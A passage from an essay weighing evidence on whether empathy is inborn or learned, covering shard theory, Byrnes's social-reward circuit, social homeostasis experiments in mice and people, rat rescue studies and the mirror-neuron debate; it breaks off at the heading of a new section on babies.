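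The study is good evidence that context changes empathy, and the early response suggests that something had sustained empathy into adolescence, but the study doesn't show what. If context only scales an estimate that is falling to zero, the estimate still reaches zero. If the friend-or-enemy check issues real rewards, the value can last, but then the brain has a social reward. Millidge allows that the check might be learned, in which case something had to reward the learning. Byrnes asked him how this region tells friends from enemies, a question Byrnes hasn't fully answered about his own circuit. Their positions are fairly close. Millidge describes the spillover as raw material that evolution can shape, and Byrnes thinks the shaping accounts for nearly all of the resulting kindness.

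A reader of *Against empathy-by-default* suggested that no special circuit is needed if children depend on others enough. Babies can't look after themselves, and they often get food or a cuddle when their caregiver is happy. Suppose the baby in the toy example gets a reward of 1 on three of every ten occasions when her mother is happy. The value of her mother's happiness then settles around the average reward of 0.3, just as it would with an innate drive. While the child still depends on her mother, nobody could tell the two explanations apart from that value alone.

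Kindness learned for its benefits would differ from kindness valued for its own sake once the benefits stopped. Byrnes didn't drive as a child, because it was illegal, dangerous and taboo, but he started without a second thought once he was old enough. People also stop wearing winter coats when they travel to the tropics. He thinks people would drop kindness learned for its benefits just as easily, and he notes that teenagers are notoriously indifferent to their parents' well-being even while they still depend on it. The reader answered that being nice remains useful in nearly every setting, so people seldom have a reason to unlearn it. That seems right about a lot of ordinary decency. But someone who is nice only for the benefits would betray a friend once betrayal brought greater ones, and that isn't kindness in the sense at issue here. The reader came to think that both processes contribute,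 with some inborn help, such as pleasure in smiles, to get things started.

Parents can't directly reward a child for caring because, as Byrnes points out in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, they can't look inside her head and reward the right thought. She learns whatever works best for her own reward function while her parents are around, which may be only how to seem kind.

Matthew Barnett, another participant in the discussion, thinks people in a society with working laws learn that they don't gain by hurting others, and then come to regard it as wrong rather than merely unwise. Byrnes replied that it's also generally wise to use a bookmark and to wear shoes that fit, yet nobody is morally horrified when people don't. Barnett accepted that only some useful habits become moral ones, and suggested that people moralize the habits they are taught to see in moral terms,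 perhaps because others trust people who sincerely hold principles. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the teaching works. Byrnes thinks it works because people have an inborn drive to follow the norms of those they admire.

Finally, people may protect their values once they have formed them. *Shard Theory*, a 2022 overview of Pope and Turner's theory by another researcher in their circle, describes someone who turns down a top law school because she expects it to feed an egotistical streak she dislikes. Most people avoid heroin for a similar reason. They know it would be hugely rewarding, but they foresee that it would make them neglect everything they now care about. A kind person might likewise avoid a job that she expects would make her callous.

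This probably does happen with adults, but it comes too late to preserve Millidge's spillover. A baby can't foresee how an experience will change her. A mistaken liking for other people's pleasure also leads her toward the experiences that correct it. The more she watches her friend being hugged, the sooner she learns that watching brings her no reward. A mistaken dislike of other people's pain could last longer, since someone who always looks away never finds out that seeing it doesn't hurt her. But she has then learned to look away, not to help. Self-protection can explain how kindness survives temptation once a person has it, but something else has to sustain it through early childhood.

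### Shard theory and the genome's blind spot

In shard theory, crude inborn rewards play that role. Alex Turner argues for treating them as crude in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). He considers a possible solution to what Byrnes calls the symbol grounding problem. If everyone's concept of a person forms in roughly the same place relative to other concepts, genes could build a circuit that reads from that place. But the brains of people born blind are organized quite differently, so the circuit would read from the wrong place, and they should lose whatever concern for others it was supposed to produce. Since people born blind do care about others, Turner infers that no such circuit explains why people care.

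Turner has no objection to an inborn detector for cute faces, because the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye are in predictable places, so genes can specify connections to them. He concludes that the inborn part of human values is fairly simple, consisting of rewards for things the senses can detect, plus the general layout and settings of the learning system.

Several readers thought Turner had ruled out too much. One gave the example of imprinting in chicks, where an inborn circuit responds to something like a large, nearby, moving object, which is almost always the mother. Meanwhile, the learning part of the brain forms a much better concept of her, which gradually takes over. The crude circuit never has to find the concept "mother", and it fails in the way one would expect, with chicks imprinting on a human or a glider that turns up at the right time. The reader suggested that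 human empathy starts in the same way, from inborn responses to expressions, voices and pupils. Turner doubted that this counts as reliably locating learned concepts, and the reader granted that it works only when the early surroundings are normal.

A later critic argued that evolution had built control systems for the body long before the cortex existed, and that the cortex learns partly by predicting their signals. The critic's example was that the thought of a dangerous-looking man with a weapon sets off old fear circuits. In the discussion of *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner agreed that he should have said more about this and that the genome may have more access than he had supposed. He also asked for evidence that this access extends to abstract concepts, which the critic's example doesn't provide. Turner's argument still seems strong against genes that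 point directly at the idea of a friend's welfare, but it has little force against indirect routes such as Byrnes's circuit.

The overview uses a baby and a lollipop to show how a crude reward could turn into a complicated value. The baby moves more or less at random until a lollipop lands on his tongue and the sugar triggers an inborn reward. The reward strengthens whatever his brain was doing over perhaps the last 30 seconds. This is imprecise, because it strengthens any twitch he happened to make as well as his reaching for a bright red disk. Over many lollipops, the reaching keeps leading to sugar and the twitch doesn't, so the reaching grows stronger and links up with other useful habits, such as crying until someone brings the red disk closer.

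Suppose an inborn detector makes a friend's smile rewarding to a girl. Each smile strengthens a range of things she was doing or thinking, such as telling a joke, sharing a toy or wanting her friend to feel better. Wanting him to feel better leads to smiles in many situations, so it could grow into a strong, general motive. It would then be real concern, even though the detector responds only to the shape of a mouth. But flattery and clowning also lead to smiles, and nothing in the theory so far guarantees that the kind motive ends up stronger than the flattering one.

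### Where shard theory and Byrnes part

Shard theorists and Byrnes both think that the cortex learns nearly all its content during life, and that inborn rewards guide this learning and operate throughout life. Quintin Pope told the podcast AXRP in 2023 that it would be absurd for an organism's reward circuitry to switch on only after childhood. A rewarding smile is a social reward of a sort, so both theories include some social reward.

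The accounts differ in what the inborn reward responds to. Suppose the girl, now grown up, sends her friend money anonymously and will never see him smile about it. On Byrnes's account, the thought of his relief can trigger the reward by itself, so the gift rewards her each time she thinks of it. If the only inborn reward is for visible smiles, the gift brings no reward, and her wish to give has to depend on smiles she saw on other occasions. Under the simple learning rule, she should gradually learn that anonymous giving is the kind that brings no reward, just as she learned about her friend's hugs.

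Shard theorists suggest that someone who gives anonymously may value being a generous person and avoid becoming a stingy one. Pope thinks people's feedback on one another's preferences partly determines which preferences a person wants to keep. He says people care about remaining good in a way that they don't care about remaining better at one programming language than another. In *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), Millidge argues that human values are mostly concepts learned through language and only later tied to reward. A word like "generous" covers anonymous gifts as well as visible ones. These answers help explain how concern could spread beyond the people in front of us, but they also need approval, or the idea of being good, to be rewarding in some lasting way. Byrnes would say that this takes another inborn drive.

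Shard theory has had little direct testing in people. The overview's author wrote that, like most new theories, it was "probably not going to pan out", and admitted that the theory has no good explanation of why people get better with age at learning from their mistakes. *Shard theory is it true for humans*, a 2024 comparison with psychology and neuroscience, finds that the theory's emphasis on context resembles what researchers know about conditioning, but it neglects top-down influences on how people learn values.

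Researchers could settle some of the remaining questions by observing whether people's pleasure in a stranger's good luck fades when that luck repeatedly brings them nothing. If the pleasure rests on an error that learning hasn't yet corrected, it should fade, but if an inborn drive keeps rewarding it, some of it should last. Pleasure is a better test than distress because people who seem to have stopped caring about suffering may only have learned to avoid thinking about it, whereas, as Millidge notes, they would have every reason to seek out a pleasant feeling.

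Simulations could test the learning argument more directly. Millidge predicts that artificial agents raised among other agents will develop units that respond to an action no matter who performs it. Byrnes could accept that result, since he already grants the overlap in meaning. A stronger test would be to train an agent for a long time with purely selfish rewards and a good way of distinguishing itself from others, then see whether it still gives up reward to help them.

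For humans, the answer depends largely on what the inborn circuits detect. Shard theory would fit a brain that rewards only smiles and warm voices. Byrnes's view would fit better if reward neurons responded when someone merely learned that a distant friend was safe. That response could itself be learned, though, so researchers would also have to show that it lasts when nothing else rewards it.

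## Does the brain have built-in circuits for seeking company and helping others?

Experiments on mice provide fairly good evidence of an inborn drive for company. But an animal can want others nearby without caring about their welfare, so this drive falls well short of kindness. The evidence that animals also have a drive to help is weaker, and researchers still argue about it.

### How a need for company works

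Bodies keep many quantities, such as temperature, near a level they need. Physiologists call this homeostasis. It requires a detector that measures the quantity, a set point to compare it with, and a response that closes the gap. Hunger and fullness do this for food, and according to the theory of social homeostasis, animals regulate their contact with others in the same way. A simple version fits on one line:

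need = S − C

S is the amount of contact that satisfies the animal, and C is the amount it has had lately. Once C reaches S, the need is zero. If the animal's reward is the reduction in its need, company is very rewarding after days alone and only slightly rewarding after an hour with its siblings. The siblings' feelings don't affect this reward.

Mice behave much as this predicts. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult sisters from the same cage for up to five days, then measured how much they interacted during a ten-minute reunion. In all six strains, the mice interacted more after isolation. The rebound grew with the length of isolation, up to about five days, and one hour together satisfied the need that had built up over that time. Isolated mice took no extra interest in an object, so boredom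 is an unlikely explanation.

An earlier study found neurons that seem to signal the unpleasantness of being alone. Matthews, Nieh and colleagues (2016), in *Dorsal Raphe Dopamine Neurons Represent the Experience of Social Isolation*, kept male mice alone for 24 hours and examined dopamine neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small region of the brainstem. Isolation had strengthened the excitatory connections onto these neurons. Mice moved to a new cage as a group showed no such change, so the cause was isolation rather than novelty.

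The researchers then used optogenetics, which switches genetically altered neurons on or off with light. Switching the neurons on made mice spend more time near a young mouse, but the mice also avoided places where they had received the stimulation. The stimulation seems to create an unpleasant state that company relieves, as food relieves hunger. If the neurons signaled the pleasure of company, the mice should have sought out those places. Switching the neurons off had no detectable effect on the sociability of mice that lived in groups, but it prevented the usual rebound in sociability in mice that had been alone. In *Separable dorsal raphe dopamine projections mimic the facets of a loneliness-like state* (2025), Lee, Matthews and colleagues traced different parts of this state to different outputs of the same neurons.

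Liu and colleagues looked for the controller in the hypothalamus, which also contains the neurons for hunger and fullness. In the medial preoptic nucleus, they found one group of neurons that is active while a mouse is alone and goes quiet when its companions return. Another group does the opposite. Switching on the "isolation" neurons made mice seek contact even when they had plenty of company, and the longer the stimulation lasted before a reunion, the more they interacted afterward. Switching these neurons off weakened the usual rebound in social contact after time alone. So did switching on the "reunion" neurons, as if the mice had already had enough company. Mice avoided places where the isolation neurons had been active and preferred places where the reunion neurons had been.

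About 80 percent of the reunion neurons are inhibitory, and they connect directly to the isolation neurons, which suggests how company could switch off the need for it. Silencing the reunion neurons should then have made mice slower to tire of each other, but it didn't prolong their interactions. Liu and colleagues suggest that they may have silenced too few of the neurons, or that the brain has other ways to signal that the mice have had enough company.

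Byrnes would place his social attention reflex in the same part of the hypothalamus. But the neurons that Liu and colleagues found respond to whether a mouse has company, and the experiments give no evidence that they also respond to the companion's feelings.

### A cloth tunnel

In these mice, the controller seems to detect company mainly through touch. Blind mice had as strong a rebound as sighted ones. Three days behind a perforated divider, which let mice hear and smell their sisters but not touch them, had about the same effect as three days alone. Mice given a drug that dulls touch took longer to satisfy their need for company when reunited.

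Liu and colleagues then gave isolated mice a tunnel lined with soft cloth. After 30 trips through it, the mice were less eager for company, while trips through a bare tunnel made no difference. In recordings from a small number of neurons, running through the cloth tunnel inhibited more than 90 percent of the isolation neurons and excited about 35 percent of the reunion neurons. The effect may not be general, because a second strain showed no liking for the cloth.

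An inborn social detector can evidently be very crude, since a cloth tunnel partly satisfies a mouse's need for company. Turner and Byrnes both expect inborn detectors to be simple, so the finding doesn't favor either of them. But it suggests that touch could give general learning a starting point, as smiles do in shard theory.

### How much of this is inborn?

The isolation and reunion neurons belong to cell types identifiable by the genes they express, and they have similar functions in both strains that Liu and colleagues studied closely. Circuits built entirely by general learning would be unlikely to use the same cell types in animal after animal. The strength of the need for company also varies with genetic background. FVB mice reacted strongly to isolation and had more active isolation neurons, while two other strains reacted only weakly.

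But the mice had all lived with others before the experiments began, so the results don't show that these neurons would work normally in a mouse that had never had company. Genes could also affect the strength of a need that develops only with experience. Matthews and colleagues found that the more cagemates a mouse had lived with, the more isolation strengthened the connections onto its dorsal raphe neurons, which suggests that the need does depend on experience. Most likely, the drive is inborn and experience helps determine how much company is enough.

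### Ten hours alone

Researchers can't test for the same drive in people by switching neurons on and off with light, but they can leave people alone for a day. In *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger* (2020), Tomova and colleagues did this with 40 healthy adults who had active social lives. From 9 a.m. to 7 p.m., each person went without company, email, social media and fiction. On another day, they went without food for ten hours. After each session, the researchers scanned their brains while they looked at pictures of their favorite foods, their favorite social activities and flowers.

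After ten hours alone, 36 of the 40 participants felt lonelier. They also craved company, though less than they craved food after fasting, with average cravings of 66 for company and 80 for food on a 100-point scale. *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation* similarly reports that, in another group, missing meals affected hunger nearly twice as much as isolation affected loneliness. Loneliness and the desire for contact also rose with each hour alone, as expected of a homeostatic drive.

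The brain scans give weaker support. Tomova and colleagues looked mainly at a part of the midbrain that is rich in dopamine neurons and responds when people crave food or drugs. Within this region, the part most sensitive to reward and novelty in each person responded more to social pictures after isolation than after fasting. When the researchers used the region's anatomical boundaries instead, the difference was not statistically significant. Neither analysis found a significantly stronger response to social pictures after isolation than on an ordinary day. The response to food pictures changed more clearly and was weaker after a day alone with plenty to eat. The researchers suggest that deprivation may narrow a person's interest to whatever is missing.

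They also trained a computer program to tell from midbrain activity whether people who had fasted were looking at pictures of food or flowers. The same program could tell whether people who had been isolated were looking at social pictures or flowers, which suggests that the two cravings produce similar patterns of midbrain activity. But it was right only 54 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50, and it did almost as well on the ordinary day.

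Long-term loneliness fits the comparison with hunger less well. After ten hours alone, people who had felt lonely for a long time craved company less than other participants did, and their midbrains responded less to social pictures. Prolonged loneliness may dull the drive to seek company, or people with a weak drive may be more likely to become lonely. Tomova and colleagues could not tell which, because they measured long-term loneliness but did not cause it.

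### Do rats free each other out of concern?

Wanting company and wanting to help often lead an animal to do the same thing, because helping tends to bring animals together. This makes the best-known experiment on helping in rodents difficult to interpret. In *Helping a cagemate in need*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) put a rat in an arena with a cagemate shut in a narrow tube. The free rat could release its cagemate by tipping over a heavy door. Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to do this reliably, after about a week on average. Only five of 40 rats in comparison groups, where the tube was empty or held a toy, learned to open the door. In some of those comparisons a cagemate was loose behind a screen, so having another rat nearby was not enough to produce the behavior.

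In another version, a second tube held five chocolate chips. The rats opened both tubes about equally fast, and the freed cagemates got about 1.5 of the chips. The researchers call this sharing, though it's hard to know whether the first rat held back or just ate too slowly.

To test whether the rats only wanted company, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues changed the tube so that the trapped rat escaped into a separate arena. Over about four weeks of testing, nine rats kept opening the door for a cagemate but stopped opening it when the tube was empty. This is the study's strongest evidence that the rats wanted more than company. But all nine had already spent 12 days in the original setup, where opening the door brought them a companion.

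Silberberg, Allouch, Sandfort and colleagues (2014), in *Desire for social contact, not empathy, may explain "rescue" behavior in rats*, tested rats in the separate arenas first, and the rats opened the door less and less often. They got faster at opening it only when doing so let the two rats meet. When the researchers separated them again, the rats kept opening the door for another 27 sessions. The rats in the 2011 experiment might therefore have learned to open the door for company and then kept doing it.

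It is still odd that the rats kept opening the door for so long. Under the simple learning rule, a rat that opens a door for company should stop when no company comes. Having a cagemate just across a barrier may be rewarding enough to maintain the habit. Freeing a companion may also be rewarding in itself, but too weakly to teach a rat to open the door in the first place.

Later experiments have not settled the argument. In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) taught rats to open the door before any rat was trapped behind it, and they opened it faster and more often for a cagemate than for an empty tube. But in *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?*, rats that had learned to free others kept opening the box when it was empty, which looks more like habit. Heslin and Brown (2021) designed a test to separate helping from seeking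 contact and found no preference for helping. In a different kind of rescue, rats preferred to release a companion standing in water over a dry one. Schwartz, Silberberg and colleagues traced this preference to the attraction of the released rat's company and of being near the water.

Some critics doubt that the trapped animal needs help. Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests*, found that hamsters kept entering a tube after being locked in it. That result may not apply to rats, and an animal can like a tube but still dislike being unable to leave it. In the 2011 experiment, recordings contained alarm calls about 15 percent of the time when a rat was trapped, compared with 3 to 5 percent when the tube was empty or held a toy.

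These calls suggest another selfish motive, stopping an unpleasant noise. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues think the calls were too rare to explain the rats' behavior. For males, though, the calls were more common in the first three days, before most of the rats had learned to open the door, so they could have helped to start the habit. The researchers conclude that rats act to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat", though only the second would be concern for another.

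### Whom rats help

Three years later, a similar team asked whether rats are born preferring to help their own kind (Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues, 2014, *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*). The potential helpers were white rats of the Sprague-Dawley strain. The trapped rats came from either the same strain or the black-and-white Long-Evans strain.

| Helper's experience | Trapped rat | Helpers that learned to open the door |
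|---|---|---|
| Lived with its own strain | Cagemate of its own strain | 6 of 8 |
| Lived with its own strain | Stranger of its own strain | 10 of 12 |
| Lived with its own strain | Stranger of the other strain | 4 of 16 |
| Shared a cage with a rat of the other strain | That cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| Had earlier shared a cage with one rat of the other strain | Stranger of the other strain | 8 of 12 |
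| Grew up with the other strain from birth | Stranger of the other strain | 5 of 8 |
| Grew up with the other strain from birth | Stranger of its own strain | 1 of 8 |

Rats generally helped strangers if they had lived with a rat of the same strain as the stranger. Living with a single Long-Evans rat for about two weeks was enough for them to help other Long-Evans rats. The last two rows come from the cross-fostering experiment, in which Long-Evans mothers raised Sprague-Dawley pups alongside their own pups. As adults, the fostered rats tended to help the strain they had grown up with, and only one of eight helped its own strain.

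The fostering result is weak evidence on its own. If the trapped rat's strain made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between 5 of 8 and 1 of 8 would occur about 12 percent of the time (Fisher's exact test). The fostered rats were also more anxious than the others, and the study had no comparison group of pups raised by foster mothers of their own strain. But the rest of the table shows the same pattern. Altogether, 34 of 47 rats learned to free a rat of a familiar strain, compared with 5 of 24 for an unfamiliar strain.

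The study is good evidence against an inborn preference for one's own strain, but it doesn't show that the motive for helping is learned. An inborn drive can have learned targets, as imprinting in chicks does. Age may also matter. According to *In search of prosociality in rodents*, a review, one research team found that adolescent rats share equally with their own group and with outsiders, while adult rats do not.

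The study also does not show that the rats helped out of concern. Both rats stayed in the arena for the whole hour, so freeing the trapped rat always gave the helper a companion. A rat that merely wanted company might want it only from familiar kinds of rat. The rats that learned to open the door also fought less with the rats they released, which is consistent with wanting their company.

### Mice that groom stressed companions

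Grooming avoids part of this difficulty, because the animals are already together. Mice groom companions that have been under stress, which helps calm them. *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice* (Sun, Hong and Wu, 2026) describes experiments from Weizhe Hong's laboratory at UCLA on how experience changes this behavior. The researchers restrained male mice for 30 minutes and then returned each one to a partner, either with free contact or with a wire mesh between them. A day or two later, each mouse met another partner that had just been through the same stress.

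Both groups of mice groomed a stressed partner more than a calm one. A desire for company doesn't easily explain the difference, since a calm partner is just as available to touch. The mice may care that their partner is distressed, but they could also be responding to its smell or movements without any concern for it.

Mice groomed a new partner more if their earlier partner had been able to touch them. In a related experiment where the helper later became the stressed mouse, mice that had received more grooming also gave more. A drug that dulled touch during the first meeting weakened the effect, so physical contact itself seems to matter. Female mice showed no such effect, perhaps because they had received much less grooming. The researchers who scored the videos knew which group each mouse belonged to, so their expectations could have influenced the counts.

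Mice did not groom more after grooming another mouse, only after being groomed themselves. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that grooming stressed companions is largely innate. The inference is weak, because these were adults that had lived with other mice for at least four weeks. They could have learned the behavior long before the experiment, so that one more session taught them little. Even if grooming is innate, the amount isn't fixed. Mice groom more after being groomed, which we would not expect if the response were purely inborn.

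### From rodents to people

Of the findings in mice, the drive for company probably applies best to people. It is useful to any animal that survives better in groups, and people who spend a day alone report something like it. But a brain scan averages over many neurons, so it can't show whether humans have separate cells for social need and social satiety. Mice also need contact with fur, while touch may matter less to people, who feel less lonely after a phone call.

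Findings about concern for others are harder to extend from rodents to humans, because it isn't clear that rodents have such concern. A rat that can't leave the arena can end its own discomfort only by opening the trapped rat's door. A better test would give it a quiet, dark box to retreat to, far from the trapped rat. A rat that only wanted to end its own discomfort would hide there, while one that wanted its companion to be free would still have a reason to come out and open the door.

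None of the experiments on rodents or isolated people has identified a human brain circuit that makes another person's welfare rewarding in itself. Even a clear result in rats would not settle whether humans have one.

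## Do mirror neurons show that empathy is inborn?

Mirror neurons don't show that empathy is inborn. These brain cells fire both when an animal does something and when it sees another do the same thing, which suggested to some that the brain is built to share others' experiences. But the best-known mirror neurons respond to hand movements, and humans may acquire theirs by learning. Even if people were born with mirror neurons, the cells wouldn't make them care about others.

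### From a monkey's grip to a theory of empathy

Giacomo Rizzolatti and his colleagues discovered mirror neurons in macaque monkeys in the early 1990s. The cells lie in PF, an area of the parietal lobe, and in F5, a part of the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements. *Learning to understand others' actions* gives the example of cells that fire both when a monkey makes a precision grip, the pinch it uses to pick up something small, and when it watches an experimenter make one.

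The recordings show that one cell can respond both to performing an action and to seeing it performed. Drawing a conclusion about empathy from this requires several more claims, none of which the recordings establish.

On one view, the monkey understands the grip because the cell fires. Defenders of this view call the process embodied simulation, in which an observer runs part of the same motor process as the person she is watching and so understands the action without having to reason about it. *Motor Representation of Actions in Children with Autism* describes the result as a "pre-cognitive, direct understanding" of the action. But the monkey might recognize the grip in some other way, and the cell might fire as a result, just as people tap their feet to a song after they recognize it.

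The meaning of "understanding" is also unclear here. Catmur (2014), in *Unconvincing support for role of mirror neurons in "action understanding"*, points out that researchers have used the term for seeing an action, identifying its goal, and working out what the person intends in a particular context. A mirror neuron could help with the first without contributing to the others.

A nurse and a thief may pick up a pill bottle with the same grip, and a cell that responds to the grip carries no information about whether either of them is frightened. To connect mirror neurons with empathy, researchers have to assume that the brain handles emotions the way F5 handles grips, and recordings from F5 can't show that it does.

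The larger claim still appears in *The Long and Winding Road to Understanding Autism*, a 2025 review that presents mirror neurons as a neural basis for "action understanding, imitation, and empathy".

### What happens to the strong claims

Gregory Hickok, a neuroscientist who studies language, became the best-known critic. He disputed the idea that people recognize speech by mirroring the movements a speaker makes to produce it. He concluded that the theory was "incorrect in any strong form", according to Quanta Magazine's *Overexposure Distorted the Science of Mirror Neurons* (2024). His 2014 book, *The Myth of Mirror Neurons*, also criticized logical fallacies and contradictory data across hundreds of papers, according to BrainFacts's *What Scientists Learned Amid the Fluctuating Fad in Mirror Neurons Research*.

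People understand what a bird is doing when it flies, even though they have no wings. This shows, without any brain data, that mirroring isn't necessary for understanding actions in general. Its defenders therefore need to show that it adds to people's understanding of actions they could perform themselves.

Hickok debated Vittorio Gallese, one of the main defenders of mirror neurons, at New York University in 2015. The two got on well, but the wider backlash was harsher. Gallese told Quanta Magazine that he was still surprised by the "acrimony". Mirror neurons then largely dropped out of scientific discussion. This decline is better evidence of a change in scientific fashion than of how the brain works, because researchers had oversold the cells and could then have overreacted against them.

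*What Happened to Mirror Neurons?* (Heyes and Catmur, 2022), a review of a decade of research, is a better guide. Studies of patients with brain damage and experiments that stimulate a brain area can show whether a task depends on that area, which recordings alone can't. Such studies suggest that the areas containing mirror neurons help people distinguish types of grip but not infer what someone intends. These areas also seem to help people copy the form of a body movement. There is good evidence that the motor system helps people tell speech sounds apart in noisy conditions, but it remains unclear whether mirror neurons are responsible. Hickok therefore seems to have been right to reject the strong theory, though a modest version of it may survive.

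Heyes and Catmur also report that researchers tried and failed to find evidence for the "broken-mirror" theory, which attributes autism to faulty mirror neurons.

Both reviewers had argued against the grander claims for years, so they weren't neutral judges. The entry *Mirror Neurons* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science is more open to the other side, and describes work suggesting that people's movements carry information about their intentions. Someone who reaches for a cup to drink from it may move slightly differently from someone who means to put it away, and an observer's motor system might detect the difference. Even then, the observer would know only what the person was about to do with the cup.

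### Learning to mirror

Heyes thinks mirror neurons develop through the same associative learning that she uses to explain emotional contagion. On her account, babies start life with visual neurons that respond to actions and separate motor neurons that produce them. Heyes (2010) argues that some motor neurons become mirror neurons when a baby sees and performs similar actions close together in time and one predicts the other. Babies get this experience when they watch their own hands, look in a mirror or have an adult imitate them. Dance and sports training can provide it later in life.

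The requirement that one event predicts the other is easy to overlook. Psychologists often measure it with a simple difference:

contingency = P(sees the action | performs it) − P(sees the action | doesn't perform it)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mother smiles 60 percent of the times her baby smiles and 20 percent of the time otherwise. The contingency is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the baby's smile predicts her mother's and a link can form. If the mother smiles 60 percent of the time whatever the baby does, the baby sees a smile while smiling just as often, but the contingency is zero, so the link should not form. This is why an adult who imitates a baby could teach her more than one who merely smiles a lot.

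If mirror responses come from experience, different experience should change them. Catmur, Walsh and Heyes (2007) tested this with finger movements in *Sensorimotor Learning Configures the Human Mirror System*. They applied magnetic pulses to the part of the brain that controls movement and measured the response in the hand muscles that move the index and little fingers. A larger response means the brain is closer to moving that finger. At first, participants responded more strongly in the same finger they saw moving. After they were trained to move one finger while watching the other move, they responded more strongly in the finger they did not see moving.

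This poses a problem for embodied simulation. *More mirror neuron mania* (2007), a post on Hickok's blog Talking Brains, notes that an action-based theory treats the observer's motor activity as a sign of what she understands. If that activity were her understanding, a trained participant who saw an index finger move should mistake it for a little finger, which is very hard to believe.

The experiment is weaker evidence about where mirror responses come from. Catmur and colleagues concluded that these responses are "neither wholly innate nor fixed once acquired". The second half is well supported, but the first is less certain because adults can unlearn something inborn. For example, most people like sweet things from birth, yet one bad bout of food poisoning can put them off a particular dessert for years. Training adults to reverse a response shows that learning is powerful enough to create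 it, but doesn't show that the response originally came from learning.

Press, Catmur and colleagues (2012), from the same circle of researchers, add a little more evidence in *fMRI Evidence of 'Mirror' Responses to Geometric Shapes*. They trained people to associate shapes with hand actions, then scanned their brains using a method that relies on cells responding less strongly when they have just responded to something similar. A weaker response can suggest that the same group of cells handles both a sight and an action. After the training, they found signs of mirror responses to the shapes. Evolution can hardly have prepared the brain to mirror geometric shapes, so learning can evidently build these responses from nothing. The result also makes it harder to treat a mirror response as a sign of fellow feeling, since shapes have no feelings.

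Mirror responses are fast. Cavallo, Heyes and colleagues (2013), in *Timecourse of mirror and counter-mirror effects measured with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, measured them about 200 milliseconds after a movement began. This speed doesn't show that the responses are inborn, because practice also makes skills automatic. Fluent readers, for example, can't look at a word without reading it, even though they had to learn to read.

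Newborns would provide a more direct test, because they have had little time to link sights with movements. If a baby who has never seen her own face sticks out her tongue when an adult does, and matches other gestures too, then some connection between seeing and doing probably exists at birth. Psychologists still dispute whether newborns copy people, so neither side can rely much on this evidence. Older babies provide a weaker test because they have had more time to learn such links. Cook, Bird and colleagues argue in *Mirror Neurons* that infants get ample experience of seeing and doing the same things together, which they call the "wealth of the stimulus".

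Genes might also guide the learning, perhaps by making babies attend to hands and faces, without supplying the finished link. Heyes and Catmur think the evidence favors general associative learning instead, but according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the debate continues. *Learning to understand others' actions* argues that mirror neurons may develop by association and still help with understanding, just as a child learns to read and then uses reading to find things out.

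### Mice that watch fights

A discovery in mice makes a better case for inborn mirroring. Stanford researchers recorded from a small region of the hypothalamus that drives aggression in male mice. *Scientists discover mirror neurons in mice and find they're tuned to aggression* (Bai, 2023) describes how they let a male watch through a clear divider while another attacked an intruder. Nearly the same cells were active in the watcher as in the fighter. They fired only while the watcher was facing the fight, and not in the dark. They also didn't fire when the watcher saw other mice grooming, sniffing or running on a wheel.

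When the researchers silenced these cells, mice made about a third as many attacks and threats as usual. When they switched the cells on, mice attacked male intruders three times as often, attacked females, and rattled their tails at their own reflections. Bai writes that this was the first evidence of mirror neurons controlling the behavior they respond to, and that nobody has done equivalent experiments on the monkey cells.

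The cells responded to fights even in mice that had never fought or seen a fight, which is the most important finding for the question of origins. Heyes's account doesn't easily explain this, because such a mouse has had no chance to see fighting while doing it. The finding fits Byrnes's view better, because these cells, unlike those in monkeys, are in a part of the brain that he thinks has inborn logic.

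Another laboratory has reproduced part of the result. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, noted that the Stanford group had sampled relatively few neurons, so they recorded from an overlapping class of cells in the same region. They studied a pattern of activity that builds up during a fight and then lingers, which they think reflects how aggressive the animal's state is. About 70 percent of the cells that contributed to this pattern did so both when a mouse fought and when it watched a fight. In this comparison, however, the mice fought first and watched afterward, so it supports the overlap but does not test the claim about inexperienced mice, which still depends on the Stanford study.

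It's also debatable whether these are mirror neurons in the original sense. *To see is to experience* (2023), a commentary in *Cell*, suggested that they might help mice understand what others are going through. A scientist quoted by Careaga in *Mouse Brain Cells Activate When They Witness a Fight* was more doubtful, because most evidence links this region to producing aggression rather than to anything cognitive. The opponent's smell triggers the cells in a fighter, while the sight of the fight triggers them in a watcher. That looks to me less like mirroring than like an alarm with two triggers, since a male who sees a fight nearby may soon be in one.

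### Why a matching response isn't concern

These cells don't seem to make a mouse kind. They drive attack, so a watcher whose cells match a fighter's has more in common with the attacker than with the victim. A shared response can spread violence as well as sympathy. The Stanford researchers didn't study how watching affected the watchers, but Adjei, Qasem and colleagues (2025) did so in a similar setting in *Familiarity Gates Socially Transmitted Aggression via the Medial Amygdala*. Male mice became more aggressive after watching a familiar mouse attack an intruder, but not after watching an unfamiliar attacker. Females didn't become more aggressive in either case.

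Brain activity that matches another animal's action also doesn't show how the observer values that action. A 2024 preprint, *Aggression experience and observation promote shared behavioral and neural changes*, compared mice that fought with mice that only watched, recording from many regions below the cortex. In the networks that generate behavior, watching produced widespread activity like that of fighting, but the signals associated with reward and with learning about threats differed in important ways. At least in this case, the brain represented the action similarly for self and other but evaluated it differently.

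That is a problem for Millidge's attempt to derive concern directly from overlap, but less so for Byrnes, whose circuit can turn the same readout into compassion or spite. The preprint is about fighting, though, and a mouse's brain may not treat a companion's pain the same way.

If researchers did find human cells that respond both to one's own pain and to a friend's, the girl at nursery would have a quick way to tell that her friend is hurt, but so would a bully. Whatever makes her friend's relief good for her could be inborn or learned, whether or not she was born able to recognize his pain.

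## Are babies kind before anyone teaches them?

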